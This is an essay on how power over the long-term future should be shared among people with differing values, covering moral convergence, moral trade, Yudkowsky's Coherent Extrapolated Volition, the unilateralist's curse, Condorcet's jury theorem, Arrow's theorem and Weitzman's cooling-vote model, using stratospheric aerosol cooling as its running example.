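If there are no moral truths, nobody can justify holding power by claiming to know them. This removes one argument for concentrating power, but it doesn't establish that everyone should have an equal say, because that is also a moral claim. Anti-realists, who think there are no moral truths, will support an equal say if they care about equality, but those who care only about getting their own way will support it only if other people can force them to.

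Most anti-realists still think people can be wrong about what they value. On one common view, what is good from a person's standpoint is whatever she would endorse after learning the facts and reflecting carefully. If everyone would endorse the same things after reflection, it might matter little who ruled, as long as the ruler reflected. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, reports that a surprising number of people believe something like this. Some of them hold quite anti-realist views but think a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible. By contrast, a realist who thinks moral truth is hard to find could reasonably want power spread widely.

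C. S. Lewis thought that anti-realism had a worse implication. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined a generation with the power to decide the values of everyone born after it. He argued that such power could only be tyranny unless an objective morality bound rulers and ruled alike. In *On the abolition of man* (2024), Joe Carlsmith replies that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Suppose someone can bring either Alice or Bob into existence, and chooses Bob because he will love joy, whereas Alice would love only paperclips. Bob is as free as anyone else, and the choice overrides nothing he wants. It would be different if Alice already existed and someone broke into her house to alter her brain.

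This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Lewis, because a worldwide vote can still concentrate power in one generation. Carlsmith himself points out that even if every living person took part in such a decision, they would be a tiny group compared with the future people it affected.

### Whether people would come to agree

Much therefore depends on moral convergence, in which different people reach the same moral views after reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines how likely this is in a world with very advanced AI. They start from a claim they defend elsewhere, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If they are right, rough agreement won't be enough, because most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes a future good and want to act on it.

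People today seem to agree about a lot because nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a new hospital. But if technology could reshape minds, the believer in pleasure might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the believer in satisfied desires would consider a disaster.

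Pressure also accounts for some agreement. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also reflected very little so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but are far apart after a hundred miles even if their directions differed only slightly.

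Past moral progress isn't strong evidence of convergence either. Most people now think the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy were improvements, but people who grew up with modern values would naturally prefer them. The trend may also have causes that won't last. If liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, they may fade in an economy that no longer needs human labour. Progress may also have depended on victims of injustice being able to protest, strike and organise. The 200 million or so chickens slaughtered each day can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

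Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are more likely to converge on the same values if moral realism is true, but they expect the correct view to strike most people as weird. People who suspected that it would demand great sacrifices might avoid learning it. Others might accept it without changing how they live, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

If anti-realism is true, what people morally ought to do is closer to what they already want, but they have less reason to converge. To reach the same conclusions, even two people who decided to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had yet. They would also need to reflect in similar ways, for example by weighing gut feelings against simple principles similarly. Small differences at the start could lead to very different conclusions.

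Advanced AI could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people would still choose their own AI advisers, and politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Greater wealth also might not make people much more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

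These arguments make precise agreement look unlikely, but they matter most if precise agreement is necessary. The twenty governments need to agree about one cooling programme, not share a theory of the best possible experience, and their shared belief that famine is terrible may help them agree.

### Trade between people who still disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only a minority reach the correct view, as long as that minority can trade with others. In a moral trade, people with different values each get an outcome they consider better. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, he can start recycling in return for her not dropping litter. Similarly, people with fairly ordinary values could keep the Milky Way while those who want as much happiness as possible took the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they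 wanted. In general, how much a small minority gains depends on its share of power and on how far values differ, and formal models can estimate that gain.

Trade works less well when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two people who each want everyone to worship only their own god can offer each other less than either could offer an environmentalist. In the aerosol case, hot countries could pay for irrigation in countries that fear drought, but a government that objects to anyone setting the world's temperature may refuse any payment.

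Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value, especially if suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness or matters more. They admit they haven't studied the problem closely. In the aerosol case, a government with its own fleet could demand money to keep its planes on the ground, so letting every country act alone would give all twenty a way to make such threats.

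Concentrated power could also prevent trade, because a small ruling group may include nobody with the correct view, and people without power have little to offer. Under majority rule, the majority may ban something that a minority values greatly. MacAskill cites MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries forbid. Somebody who cared only about pleasure might see this as a ban on the best goods that money can buy. Trade therefore seems to need many groups with their own resources and some protection from the majority, which a simple vote doesn't guarantee.

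MacAskill's best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will achieve something like 5–10% of the value it could, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. Nobody can check such an estimate, but it reflects his view that trade offers hope while falling far short of guaranteeing a good future.

### What everyone would want on reflection

Another approach is to work out what people would agree on after reflection and act on that now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do this for all of humanity. He gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and still gives Fred box A is doing what he said but not really helping him.

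The AI Yudkowsky proposed would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would still want to avoid being killed by a rogue AI, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so Yudkowsky's AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

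This differs from majority rule because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to prevent something than to bring it about, and he thought the AI's programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. But leaving alone whatever people disagree about would still favour one side in the aerosol dispute, because the planes would stay on the ground.

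#### Whose wishes count

Someone also has to decide whose wishes the AI should consult. Arbital's version includes every living human, even infants and members of tribes that have never heard of AI, but leaves out animals and the dead. It excludes animals because the AI will protect them anyway if people would care about them after reflection. The animals' safety then depends on human goodwill. A commenter on the article objected that giving all living people equal weight is only one of many choices. One could instead weight people by their present influence, or include everyone who has ever lived.

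The result might also be terrible. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people would still want to own artificial people as slaves, even after reflection. It proposes a veto based on what the project's contributors would want after reflection. If they rejected the result, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would disregard others if given unchecked power. This would be a sensible safeguard against slavery, but it would give a small group special power over everyone else, which is much of what the proposal was supposed to avoid.

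The method of combining wishes can also give a few people enormous power. A 2023 addition to the article credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this. Suppose people negotiate over the future, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if the talks fail. 1% of them sincerely want hell for everyone else, and the other 99% want a wonderful world. If the 99% count a wonderful world as worth 1, an empty one as 0 and a hellish one as −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them. They would do better to let the 1% have the entire future, as long as there was no hell in it.

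#### Which self counts

Even for one person, it isn't obvious which wishes to extrapolate. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would have the AI follow the wishes of the person Fred hopes to become, so it would not help with the murder.

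We can easily say which side of Fred is better, but weakness of will makes the problem harder. With more self-control, the president would keep the planes on the ground, as she thought best. But in Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and then can't bring himself to do it. With more self-control and the same beliefs, he would have sent Jim back. Better information might change Huck's beliefs, but someone still has to choose whether his sympathy should correct his principles or the reverse. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control leaves open which parts of a person should control the others.

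Whoever makes that choice has a great deal of power. Yudkowsky thought people should be very reluctant to do this to each other. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants. An AI's support probably wouldn't make the politician's claim much safer unless Fred could check how the AI had reached its answer.

### Whether to trust other people's values

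Yudkowsky also argues that human value is fragile. He thinks the future could lose almost all its worth if a very powerful AI pursued a goal that left out one important thing, such as novelty or contact with reality. Two goals may lead to the same actions in everyday life but to completely different ones when taken to an extreme.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why small differences in values would be so dangerous in a powerful AI but not in a powerful human. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe that repeated one perfect experience forever, which Yudkowsky would consider a catastrophe. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise pleasure, often think like negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering, and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, one group might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it to prevent suffering.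 Humans probably differ less from each other than from an AI, since they have similar brains and upbringings. But nobody has shown that the differences are small enough for anyone to safely trust another human with that much power.

The same argument would give a person reason to distrust her own future self, since her values may change slightly when she reads a book or falls in love. The only safe ruler would then be herself at this moment. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would use such power far better than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, and he concludes that the problem lies largely in anyone having so much power. People have always had different values, and they have managed to live together partly because nobody could impose theirs on everyone else.

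This is a good argument for a balance of power, but Carlsmith adds that balance alone isn't enough. If many AI systems shared power but none cared about people, the lack of a dictator would be little comfort.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a calculation to argue against everyone seeking as much power as possible. Suppose that values don't converge, and that someone holds a billionth of the world's power. By his own values, the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if he controlled everything. Increasing his power a hundredfold would raise this to a millionth. Now suppose that values do converge, and that a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of what it could. He would then gain about as much by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, since 0.00001 × 0.1 is also a millionth. He could do that without seizing power. But the comparison depends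 on how likely convergence is, and few people can be confident of improving humanity's chances by even one in 100,000.

#### Tolerance as a value

Carlsmith (2024) argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* that human values include ways of treating people whose values differ. Asking whose ideals match one's own may therefore be the wrong test. Clippy is an imaginary AI that would kill everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine a group of humans who also love paperclips but are kind and obey the law. They fill their garages with paperclips and bother nobody. Most people would find this a waste of money, but in a liberal society they would leave the group alone.

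There is an important difference between wanting strange things and taking other people's lives and property to get them. Carlsmith thinks good people give some weight to what others want just because others want it. A powerful person who did this would be much less dangerous than one who had attractive ideals but didn't.

This tolerance has limits. Carlsmith doesn't think parents may abuse their children in private, and he accepts that people dispute where one person's sphere ends and another's begins. Tolerance would protect the mosque in Masley's town but would not settle the dispute over aerosols.

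### Security and careful thought

If people need time to work out what they value, they also need protection from rivals while they do it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, has proposed separating deliberation from competition. Competition rewards the habits and beliefs that help people win, which may not be the ones they would choose on reflection. Alice and Bob could agree to stop competing, but this is hard because even ordinary economic growth gives somebody an advantage. Christiano suggests that they could let trustworthy AI systems earn money for them and defend them while they deliberate, and later tell the AIs how to use what they had gained.

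The researcher Wei Dai replied that people may deliberate badly even when perfectly safe. He suspected that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies that lacked them lost wars or fell behind. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift like fashions in clothing, and people might ask their AIs to make bad ideas permanent. Dai thought that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to failures that are harder to avoid.

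Neither had much evidence for his number. Christiano saw little sign that societies get stuck permanently, and Dai answered that nobody can observe the far future. But Christiano agreed that competition catches some mistakes. He also agreed that letting people lock in a bad view is one of the main dangers, so he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. That would limit individual freedom, but people who later changed their minds could still act on their new views.

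### Whether disagreement is worth keeping

Disagreement may be useful as well as a problem to solve or manage. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in *Outline of “Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor”*, sketch several arguments for this, though they say none is conclusive. In their view, it may be good for people to disagree about what should happen, for example about whether to punish a student who has plagiarised or give her a second chance. This goes further than saying that people with the same goal should do different jobs.

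One reason is that some moral temperaments tend not to occur in the same person. A person who is quick to anger at injustice may overlook reasons for sympathy, and a very sympathetic person may overlook reasons for anger. A community with both kinds of people will notice more than either would alone. Another reason, from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, is that if every scientist worked on the theory with the best evidence, nobody would explore the less likely ones. Moral outsiders may similarly explore ideas that others neglect. Most of their ideas will be wrong, but the first people to call for the abolition of slavery were also outsiders.

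On the aerosol question, this is a good reason to listen both to people who think first of heat deaths and to people who think first of consent, but a weaker reason to give each group power. In court, lawyers argue opposing sides, but a judge or jury decides. People with different values do need the power to act if the aim is to try out different ways of living. Towns can do that with schools or drug laws, but the world has only one climate, so it can't try two and compare them.

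Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, goes further, claiming that moral diversity is good even apart from its benefits. He asks readers to imagine a planet that nobody on Earth will ever see. He expects most to hope that it has many kinds of life, and inhabitants who disagree about art and ethics. He thinks diversity is valuable in ethics too, because moral questions often have no single best answer, and because the moral values of a farmer or a lawyer are tied to how each of them lives.

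Schwitzgebel admits that he has described his view vividly without arguing for it. A commenter on his essay objected that being right should come first. If causing a drought is seriously wrong, some governments' approval hardly makes the world better. Schwitzgebel's claim is more plausible within limits, and he sets some by excluding Nazis and genocide. Even within those limits, it supports variety in what people think and do more clearly than it supports an equal share of power. A dictator could keep a planet as varied as the one Schwitzgebel hopes for, but its inhabitants would rely on her continuing to like variety, much as Pettit's slave relies on his master's kindness.

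## Models of decision rules: anyone may act, anyone may block, or the majority decides

The simplest models of decision rules assume that all governments want what is best for everyone and disagree only because each has made its own errors in estimating the effects of cooling. Even on this generous assumption, the choice of rule has a large effect on how often harmful projects go ahead.

### When anyone may act

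Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use a version of the aerosol case. Nineteen of twenty nations decide against cooling. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the planet cools by almost 1°C. None of the twenty is selfish or generally biased towards cooling. The unilateralist's curse arises because the decision falls to the most optimistic nation, and the highest of twenty honest estimates is probably too high. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates what an oil field is worth tends to win it and pay too much.

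The model has three parts:

1. A project has a true value V, which is the same for everyone and is negative if the project does more harm than good.
2. Each of N governments estimates V with a random error. The errors are independent of each other, and are as likely to be too high as too low.
3. Each government acts if its own estimate is above zero.

Suppose the project is harmful, and let p be the chance that any one government mistakes it for a good one. Each government gets it right with probability 1 − p, so all N get it right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

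The risk that somebody acts wrongly grows quickly with the number of governments that may act. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A single government acts wrongly only if its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one acts is about 58% if any of five governments may act, and about 97% if any of twenty may. A majority of five would approve the project only about 3% of the time, because at least three would have to make the same large mistake independently.

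The curse is weaker when the harm is easier to see. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of twenty governments acts is about 37%. The curse also matters less if somebody can undo the project, for example by grounding the planes. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that reversing a mistake still wastes resources, and that governments that disagree could spend heavily on undoing each other's work.

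### When anyone may block

A veto creates the opposite risk, that one mistaken government will block a good project. Suppose cooling would be good, with a true value of +1, and all five governments must agree to it. Each has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a harmful project, so the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 58%. With twenty governments, the chance is 97%.

Five members of the United Nations Security Council have a veto. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, but note that governments often defend them by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

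The same calculation gives these results for each rule:

| Rule | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| One government decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five may act | 58% | under 0.1% |
| Any one of twenty may act | 97% | under 0.1% |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 58% |
| All twenty must agree | under 0.1% | 97% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| Majority of twenty | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

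If the only choice were between letting anyone act and letting anyone block, the better rule would depend on whether it was worse to allow a bad project or to stop a good one. A veto would make sense for a project that might kill millions, while letting anyone act would make sense for a project that might save millions and could do little damage. A majority vote makes both mistakes rare, but only if the governments' errors are independent.

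### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good, or block something alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel out the bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

The first is to share information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot keep disagreeing. Real people often still disagree, even after a full briefing. They may also not know who else could act, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV must decide whether to publish.

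The second is for each government to set itself a stricter threshold. A government's decision matters only if all the others decide against acting, so it should ask what it would believe about the project if it learned that they had. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true values of projects cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two governments, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. In the earlier example, using this threshold reduces the chance that four governments let a harmful project go ahead from about 50% to 9%. However, a good project with a value of +1, which would almost always have gone ahead, now does not go ahead about 6% of the time. Few governments could do this calculation for a real technology, because its effects can rarely be expressed as a single number.

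The third is to defer to the group when acting, even while still disagreeing with it. A government might obey existing law, or hold a majority vote with the others that could act. If no vote is possible, it might imagine one, and act only if it thinks the majority would agree. This last version can go wrong if the government mistakenly assumes the others share its views, because it will then imagine a majority in favor and act.

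Deferring to a single person would work too. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that only the tallest person who could act may decide. The choice is arbitrary, but it avoids the curse because a person chosen this way is no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. In the example above, she makes each mistake 16% of the time, compared with a 97% chance that at least one of twenty people acts wrongly when each can act alone. The curse is therefore an argument against giving many people the ability to act alone, not a general argument for distributing or concentrating power.

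Holding a real vote also requires deciding who can vote. If three governments could cool the planet and two want to, a vote among the three will approve it, even if almost everyone else in the world is opposed. Other countries may have been able to buy planes but decided long ago that cooling was a bad idea, and leaving them out would bias the vote towards supporters. But it seems unfair to give a vote to a government that intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise these problems but don't resolve them.

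### Whether people fall for it

The basic model assumes that each government acts on its own estimate without considering what the others might know. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on an online forum, shows that rational people with a shared goal wouldn't ignore what the others might know. It adapts a result about juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998).

In one hypothetical case, fifteen scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's impression of it is right 75% of the time. A scientist who favours publishing realises that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are all silent, they probably think publication is harmful, so she should stay silent too. She then realises that the others will have reasoned the same way, so she can't infer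 what they think from their silence and should trust her own impression after all.

With these numbers, one stable solution is for each scientist who favours publication to publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all act on their impressions. This rational strategy is a big improvement, but a majority vote among the fifteen would do much better, since it would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

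Real people seem to manage only part of this reasoning. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports average bids from a laboratory experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman (1994), in which people bid for something whose value the seller knew better than they did. Where the winner's curse was a danger, they bid 3.78 on average, although fully rational buyers would have bid about 3.00. In a mirror-image version, where the danger was bidding too little, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. In a third version with neither danger, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00. The participants seem to have overlooked what the other side's behaviour revealed, rather than being rash or timid in general.

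Experience may help people avoid the winner's curse. The forum post cites a study which found that companies bidding in US federal auctions avoided it impressively well. But those companies bid repeatedly and lose money when they get it wrong, whereas a government deciding whether to cool the planet would be making that decision for the first time.

*It Only Takes One*, a working paper on the psychology of unilateral decisions, also reports a tendency toward restraint. People dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to impose something on others even when it looks desirable. They usually still impose too often, but this reluctance reduces the problem when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. The finding is mildly reassuring about a small group of governments with planes that can spray aerosols, but less reassuring about software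 that anyone can download.

### Institutions and mavericks

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already has ways of dealing with many of these cases. He finds it hard to believe that a single city would start cooling the planet against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries would negotiate for years and share their information and estimates in the process, which is one of the remedies for the curse.

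Institutions can also make it safe for individuals to be too optimistic. Suppose a researcher's computer search suggests that a molecule might treat malaria but could have side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even though competing researchers may have rejected it, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, most entrepreneurs who ignore conventional wisdom will fail, but society gains from having people who try.

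Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing. He mentions badly regulated industries, new technologies, and disasters too rare for institutions to have learned from, such as the escape of a flu virus that researchers deliberately made more dangerous. He says future AI belongs in all three groups. Large-scale aerosol cooling would also be new, and nobody has had the chance to learn from earlier failures.

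The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the more sweeping reply that acting alone has usually been good. It lists people who did great good without waiting for permission, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have had good effects overall. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, even though most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

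Bostrom and colleagues give two answers to the claim that acting alone has done more good than harm. People may remember mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. And even if the claim is true, fear and deference may have held people back so much that the unilateralist's curse, which leads to too much action, brought them closer to the right amount. The essay's writer thinks fear and deference are still strong and that a principle of conformity would add to them.

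Some of the examples also don't fit the model. The curse arises among people who share a goal but estimate the effects of an action differently, so defiance of people with bad values is no evidence against it. Slave owners did not share Tubman's goal. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and the Catholic Church.

Historical examples also rarely compare letting anyone act with majority rule. Many famous mavericks faced an authority that could suppress them, which is closer to a veto than to a fair vote. Their success is a good reason not to let any one authority block new ideas, but it doesn't show that they would have done worse under majority rule. Suppose five people can act and every possible project is worth either +1 or −1, with errors as before. Letting anyone act does better than requiring unanimity if more than half of the projects are good, but it does better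 than a majority vote only if about 95% of them are.

The calculation also assumes that good projects do as much good as bad ones do harm. If bad projects did ten times as much harm as good ones did good, and were no easier to recognise, more than 90% of projects would have to be good before letting anyone act worked better than even requiring unanimity. Publishing a heresy rarely does harm on that scale, but releasing a virus might.

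### Why majorities are often right

Majority voting does well in the table for a reason that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. With enough voters, it becomes almost certain to be right. (The number of voters should be odd, to avoid ties.)

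For example, if 101 people are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, that rises to more than 99.9%. The theorem is closely related to the unilateralist's curse. A majority vote follows the group's middle estimate, which becomes more accurate as the group grows. When anyone may act, the highest estimate decides, and it becomes less accurate as the group grows.

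Jury theorems rest on demanding conditions, however. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have read the same reports or learned the same methods. A secret ballot doesn't remove these shared influences.

Suppose that all 101 voters rely on the same climate forecast. The forecast is sound four times in five, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. When it is misleading, each is right only 35% of the time. The average voter is still right 55% of the time, as before, but the majority is now right only about 78% of the time. Adding a million voters can't raise this above 80%, because the majority is almost always wrong when the forecast is misleading. In the extreme case, where 100 voters copy one opinion leader, the majority is right only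 as often as she is.

If voters are more often wrong than right, the theorem works in reverse. In a group of 101 people who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. People might be this unreliable when the obvious answer to a question is false.

Differences in ability cause another problem, which bears on Brennan's case for giving knowledgeable people more power. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. But about forty voters who are each right 60% of the time would match her if they judged independently, so a large group doesn't need to contain experts to compete with one. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that choosing voters by a rough guide such as a university degree may exclude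 people who would have improved the decision.

The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. If the twenty governments had already agreed to choose whatever would prevent the most deaths, there would be such an answer about cooling even if there were no moral truths. But if they had no such agreement and there were no moral truths, the theorem couldn't help them choose that standard.

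### Majorities without a shared goal

When governments have different values, one government's opposition is no longer a sign that another has made a mistake. A government that wants to prevent deaths from heat might learn that the other nineteen object to cooling on principle and still have no reason to change its estimate of how many people cooling would save, so it would see little sense in a stricter threshold. It might still obey a vote, but voting has its own problems when there are more than two options.

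Suppose that three countries must choose between starting to cool now, waiting for more tests, and banning cooling for good:

- The first prefers starting now, then waiting, then a ban.
- The second prefers waiting, then a ban, then starting now.
- The third prefers a ban, then starting now, then waiting, because it fears that years of delay would end in a rushed start during an emergency.

Of the three countries, the first and third prefer starting now to waiting, the first and second prefer waiting to a ban, and the second and third prefer a ban to starting now. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem Condorcet also discovered. Whichever option the countries choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

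Such a cycle gives great power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the countries first vote between starting now and waiting, and then put the winner against a ban, the ban wins. If they begin with waiting against a ban, they end up starting now. If they begin with a ban against starting now, they end up waiting. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can therefore get any of the three results, even though every country has an equal vote.

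A natural response is to look for a better voting system. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits what anyone could find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions that he wanted a procedure for combining people's rankings to meet. In plain words:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking for the group, never a cycle.
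- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts it higher.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and more than one voter, no procedure can meet all five conditions. Majority voting can produce the cycle, and any other system will also break at least one condition. For instance, if the countries gave two points to their first choice and one to their second, the group's preference between starting now and waiting could change merely because one country ranked a ban higher than before.

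The theorem is at most a weak argument for concentrating power. A dictator's ranking meets every condition except the fourth, and William Riker concluded in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. But consistency is a modest benefit. In the example, a dictator would still have to choose one of the three options, and she could ignore the two countries that preferred something else.

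Others reply that a reasonable procedure doesn't have to meet all of Arrow's conditions. Arrow also allowed voters only to rank the options, because he saw no meaningful way to compare how strongly different people feel. A country facing famine therefore has no more influence than one with a slight preference. If voters instead grade each option, say from "excellent" to "unacceptable", Arrow's result no longer rules out a consistent group ranking. But the countries would have to agree on what the grades mean, and each could exaggerate to get its way.

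### How much to cool

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting avoids cycles if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite, in either direction. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, points out that the three rankings in a cycle can't all fit this pattern, however the three options are lined up. In the example, if waiting lies between starting now and a ban, the third country ranks the middle option last.

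The amount of cooling does form a line, from none to a great deal. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) uses this to model the free-driver problem, in which the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. The model assumes that cooling costs nothing and that nobody can cancel out another country's cooling.

Suppose five countries of equal size want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling. If they are all free to act, the planet cools by 1.5°C. If all five must agree to any increase in cooling, the planet doesn't cool at all. If the majority decides, it cools by the middle amount, 0.5°C.

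Which of these is best depends on how bad it is to cool too much or too little. Weitzman assumes that each country's loss is proportional to the gap between the cooling it wanted and the cooling it got, but that each degree of excess hurts more than each degree of shortfall. He proposes, "somewhat arbitrarily", that it hurts three times as much. If we weight each degree of excess by 3/4 and each degree of shortfall by 1/4, the losses in the example add up to about 3.4 with 1.5°C of cooling, 0.93 with 0.5°C and 0.75 with none. The total is lowest, at 0.70, with 0.2°C of cooling.

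Weitzman proved that a simple voting rule always selects this best level. With his weights, any increase in cooling needs three-quarters of the votes, and any decrease needs one-quarter. Starting from zero, four of the five countries would vote to go up to 0.2°C, so that increase passes. Only three would vote to go on to 0.5°C, and only one would vote to return to zero, so the level stays at 0.2°C. If too much cooling and too little were equally bad, the rule would become an ordinary majority vote.

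Weitzman proposes giving countries votes in proportion to their populations. He thinks such an agreement might be slightly easier to reach than one on cutting greenhouse gases, because cooling the planet is so cheap that countries wouldn't first have to argue about who pays. But this may understate the difficulty. He cites a cost of about $8 billion a year, whereas Horton and colleagues put a large programme at tens of billions.

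The result depends heavily on every country agreeing that too much cooling is worse than too little, and on how much worse. Weitzman admits he has no strong justification for this assumption. A country where thousands are dying of heat might well think that too little is worse, and would have no reason to accept a rule that lets a little over a quarter of the world's votes stop any increase. The model also doesn't fit a country that thinks nobody has the right to set the world's temperature, because that country would object nearly as much to the first tenth of a degree as to the whole programme. If countries also disagreed about where to release the aerosols, their options would no longer lie on a single line, so voting cycles could return.

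Weitzman also gives no good reason why countries would agree to be bound by the rule. Without a rule, the country that wants the most cooling gets exactly the amount it wants. His proposal includes an executive body that could punish countries that disobey, but only if they had already accepted its authority or were too weak to resist it.

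## Models of how many people should share power when their values differ

Researchers use models of voting to study which rule a fixed list of governments should follow, and another group of models to study how many governments should be on the list. Models in the second group assume that people would still disagree about values after thinking carefully, and that some people's values are much better than others'.

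### Concentration as a gamble

MacAskill and Moorhouse worried about the real risk that a small ruling group might include nobody with the correct view, but such a group might also consist entirely of people with the correct view. Suppose that 1% of people have good values and a lottery picks the rulers. On average, people with good values get 1% of the power, however many rulers the lottery picks. If it picks one person, there is a 99% chance that people with good values get no power and a 1% chance that they get all of it. If it picks a million people, those with good values get almost exactly 1% of the power.

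In an August 2025 comment on the Forethought post about morally motivated actors, the reader OscarD wrote that concentrating power in people drawn at random "just increases the variance", meaning that it makes both very good and very bad results more likely.

Whether that matters depends on what a small share of power can achieve. If good people with 1% of the power could achieve 10% of what they would achieve with all of it, sharing power among a million people would secure 10% of the possible value, while the single ruler would secure 1% on average. If results were proportional to power, the two arrangements would be equally good. If the best results required nearly everyone to follow one plan, good people with 1% of the power would achieve almost nothing, so it would be better to gamble on a single ruler. MacAskill replied that he had the first case in mind.

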